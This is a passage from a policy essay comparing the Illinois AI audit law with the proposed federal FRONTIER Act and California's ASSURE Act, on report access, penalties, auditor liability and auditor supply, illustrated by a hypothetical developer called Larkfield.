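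The exception for similar models saves effort where another evaluation would teach people little, but the developer is the first to judge whether the models are similar. The exception for a failed search is more worrying, because a developer that offered too little money or time might find nobody willing to do the work.

### Who reads the report

An Illinois developer has 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and it must send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It must keep the full report for as long as it offers a frontier model and for five years afterward.

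State officials can also ask to see the report, but the act gives them access "with redactions". If that phrase is taken literally, the attorney general may have to decide whether to sue a company based on a report the company has redacted. But the act also exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public records requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to have some. A court could probably order a company to hand over the full report in a lawsuit, but officials would first need enough evidence to start one.

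The July bill handles this better for the largest companies. The verifier would send each assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. Officials could also request the full report and the evidence behind it. If they thought the public version left out too much, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review the redactions.

Developers can fairly object that every extra copy of a sensitive report could be stolen, and a report that explains how to get around a model's biological safeguards could be dangerous in the wrong hands. This risk is more a reason for officials to read the report in a secure room than a reason to keep it from them.

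### What follows a bad finding

In Illinois, the auditor describes any material deviations and recommends improvements, and the company doesn't have to respond. A bad audit report isn't itself an offence, but if it shows that the company broke its own framework, the attorney general can sue for civil penalties.

Under the July bill, each of the largest companies would have 14 days to tell its verifier how it planned to respond to the recommendations. The verifier would then have seven days to assess whether the plan was adequate, and the Under Secretary would receive that assessment within 30 days of the original report. But most of the penalties are for failing to file documents, withholding access or misleading officials. A company that refused to follow a recommendation would apparently not break any of these rules.

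Emergencies are the exception. A verifier that found an "imminent" catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could suspend or restrict the model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order.

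The July version therefore has strong powers for emergencies and very weak ones for ordinary failures. If a verifier found that a company's safeguards were inadequate but that disaster wasn't close, the company could keep operating for months with the same safeguards while a critical report remained on its website. Trahan's revision addresses this by adding corrective orders, which would let officials make a company fix a problem.

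The ASSURE Act would let California's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain an incident or make a company disclose information about one. It would also expand the state's definition of a reportable incident to include the loss-of-control incidents of summer 2026, and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 24 hours. The state's rules would extend to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). One of the bill's co-sponsors is the Secure AI Project, which helped shape the much milder Illinois law. The bill is early evidence for companies that opposed the Illinois audits as the start of something stricter.

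Stronger consequences also change how people behave during an audit. If a bad report can take a product off the market, staff have more reason to hide problems, and auditors have more reason to be sure before reporting one. Officials could reduce this effect by treating problems that a company finds and fixes itself more leniently than problems it conceals.

### Whether a clean audit limits liability

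Under the Illinois act, a clean audit gives a company no formal protection from lawsuits. The act preserves all rights and remedies under existing law, but doesn't create a new right for individuals to sue. Either side in a lawsuit could still show the jury an audit report as evidence of whether the company had been careful.

Some advocates of private governance would give audited companies more legal protection, and a 2025 version of California's SB 813 offered certified developers some protection against claims for injury and property damage. Such protection would give developers a reason to volunteer for audits, including demanding ones. But victims could lose their claims because of an auditor's mistake, and developers would look for the auditor that granted protection most easily. A fairer rule might protect companies only from punitive damages, so that victims could still recover their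 losses.

The July FRONTIER Act would make a licensed verifier, but not the developer, immune from almost all claims arising from a catastrophe caused by a model the verifier had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury resulting from the verifier's wilful misconduct, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence.

This is generous, but the case for some protection is strong. Suppose an auditor charges $1 million and has a one in 1,000 chance of later having to pay $1 billion in damages. The expected cost is

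0.001 × $1 billion = $1 million,

which is the whole fee. Few firms would take the work, and fewer insurers would cover them.

On the other hand, an auditor that doesn't risk paying damages has less reason to be careful. The bill relies instead on the threat of losing a licence, which may be weak if there are only two or three verifiers and the government can't easily do without one. Capping damages, for example at ten times the audit fee, would give verifiers a financial reason to be careful without bankrupting them over one mistake. Oddly, the bill's immunity covers only licensed verifiers, so an unlicensed firm that did the simpler yearly audit wouldn't be protected.

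### Who would do the work

All these rules depend on having enough people who can do the audits. In October 2026, News From The States reported, in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all*, that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory AI audits, while lawmakers were still learning about the job and its pitfalls.

Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that the government do the assessments until a private market exists. Government evaluators don't depend on developers for fees, and CAISI already tests frontier models and can connect the results with classified information about weapons and foreign hackers. But CAISI has limited staff and could face political pressure. A private market may also never develop if the government does the work, because investors have little reason to fund auditors whose only customers already get the service from the government.

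Others, including the NYU Stern Center, would build the private market now by requiring audits. Brundage's institute, AVERI, welcomed the July FRONTIER Act. Capitol Releases quotes AVERI's US policy director, Nat Purser, praising the bill's "strong auditing provisions" while asking for further improvements. Requiring audits now gives audit firms a reason to hire and train people before the first deadline. But the early audits may be poor, and developers and officials may get used to them, as happened in Gujarat.

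Hard figures on capacity are scarce. The July bill would ask the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many licensed verifiers there are and how much work they could take on.

A rough calculation gives some idea of the scale. Suppose six developers need audits, and a yearly compliance audit takes eight specialists half a year. That comes to

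6 × 8 × 0.5 = 24 person-years.

If each developer also needed eight people all year for continuing assessments, the total would rise to 24 + 48 = 72. These staffing figures are invented. A large accounting firm could hire 72 people without much trouble, but it would have to compete with the developers for people who understand frontier models.

The texts differ in how they handle a shortage of auditors. Illinois makes no exception for a shortage, so developers would have to compete for the few auditors available or accept less qualified ones. The EU lets a developer go without an outside evaluation if a genuine search for an evaluator fails. The July bill would require developers to have their precautions assessed starting one year after the Under Secretary first licenses a verifier with capacity to take on work.

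That last rule has two flaws. A single licensed firm would start the clock for every company, even if that firm could serve only one of them. The bill also sets a deadline for writing the licensing rules but none for granting the first licence, so an administration that disliked mandatory assessments could avoid them by never licensing anyone. A better rule might have CAISI step in if no verifier was available after two years, which would combine the two approaches and give officials a reason to get the market started.

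### Larkfield under two sets of rules

Suppose Larkfield earned $4 billion last year, and over the past three years earned $7 billion and spent $14 billion on AI development. Illinois would require it to have an audit, and it would be in the upper tier of the July FRONTIER Act. Larkfield still promises in its framework that safeguards will stop 99% of skilled attempts to get help with a biological weapon. Drug companies use a version with a weaker filter that stops only 94%, and Larkfield has skipped one of the retests it promised.

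In Illinois, Larkfield chooses an auditor and agrees on a fee. The auditor reads test logs in Larkfield's offices and finds both problems. It must then decide whether a company with two broken promises has "substantially complied". It could reasonably conclude that Larkfield has and still list both problems as material deviations. It has no duty to consider whether 99% was a good enough target.

Larkfield receives the report on October 1 and has until October 31 to publish it. It redacts the size of the gap between the filters, arguing that the figure would help attackers. State officials get the same redacted copy. The attorney general could sue over the broken promises, but Larkfield could amend its framework to exempt vetted drug companies, publish a justification within 30 days, and pass the next audit with the same weak filter.

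Under the July bill, Larkfield would have a similar yearly audit and would also have to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier tests both versions, interviews engineers and asks whether the precautions are adequate. If attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times against the weaker filter has a

1 − 0.94^100 ≈ 99.8%

chance of getting at least one useful answer. The verifier also has to consider how well Larkfield vets its drug company customers and how much the model helps them develop medicines. It concludes that the filter is inadequate and recommends a stronger one.

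The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and Larkfield on March 1. Larkfield replies by March 15 that it will vet customers more carefully but keep the filter. The verifier answers by March 22 that this isn't enough. By March 31, the Under Secretary has that opinion and a redacted report is public. Exempting drug companies in the framework wouldn't help Larkfield this time, because the verifier could find the amended framework inadequate too. But Larkfield could keep selling the model with the weaker filter unless the commerce secretary decided that a catastrophe was imminent.
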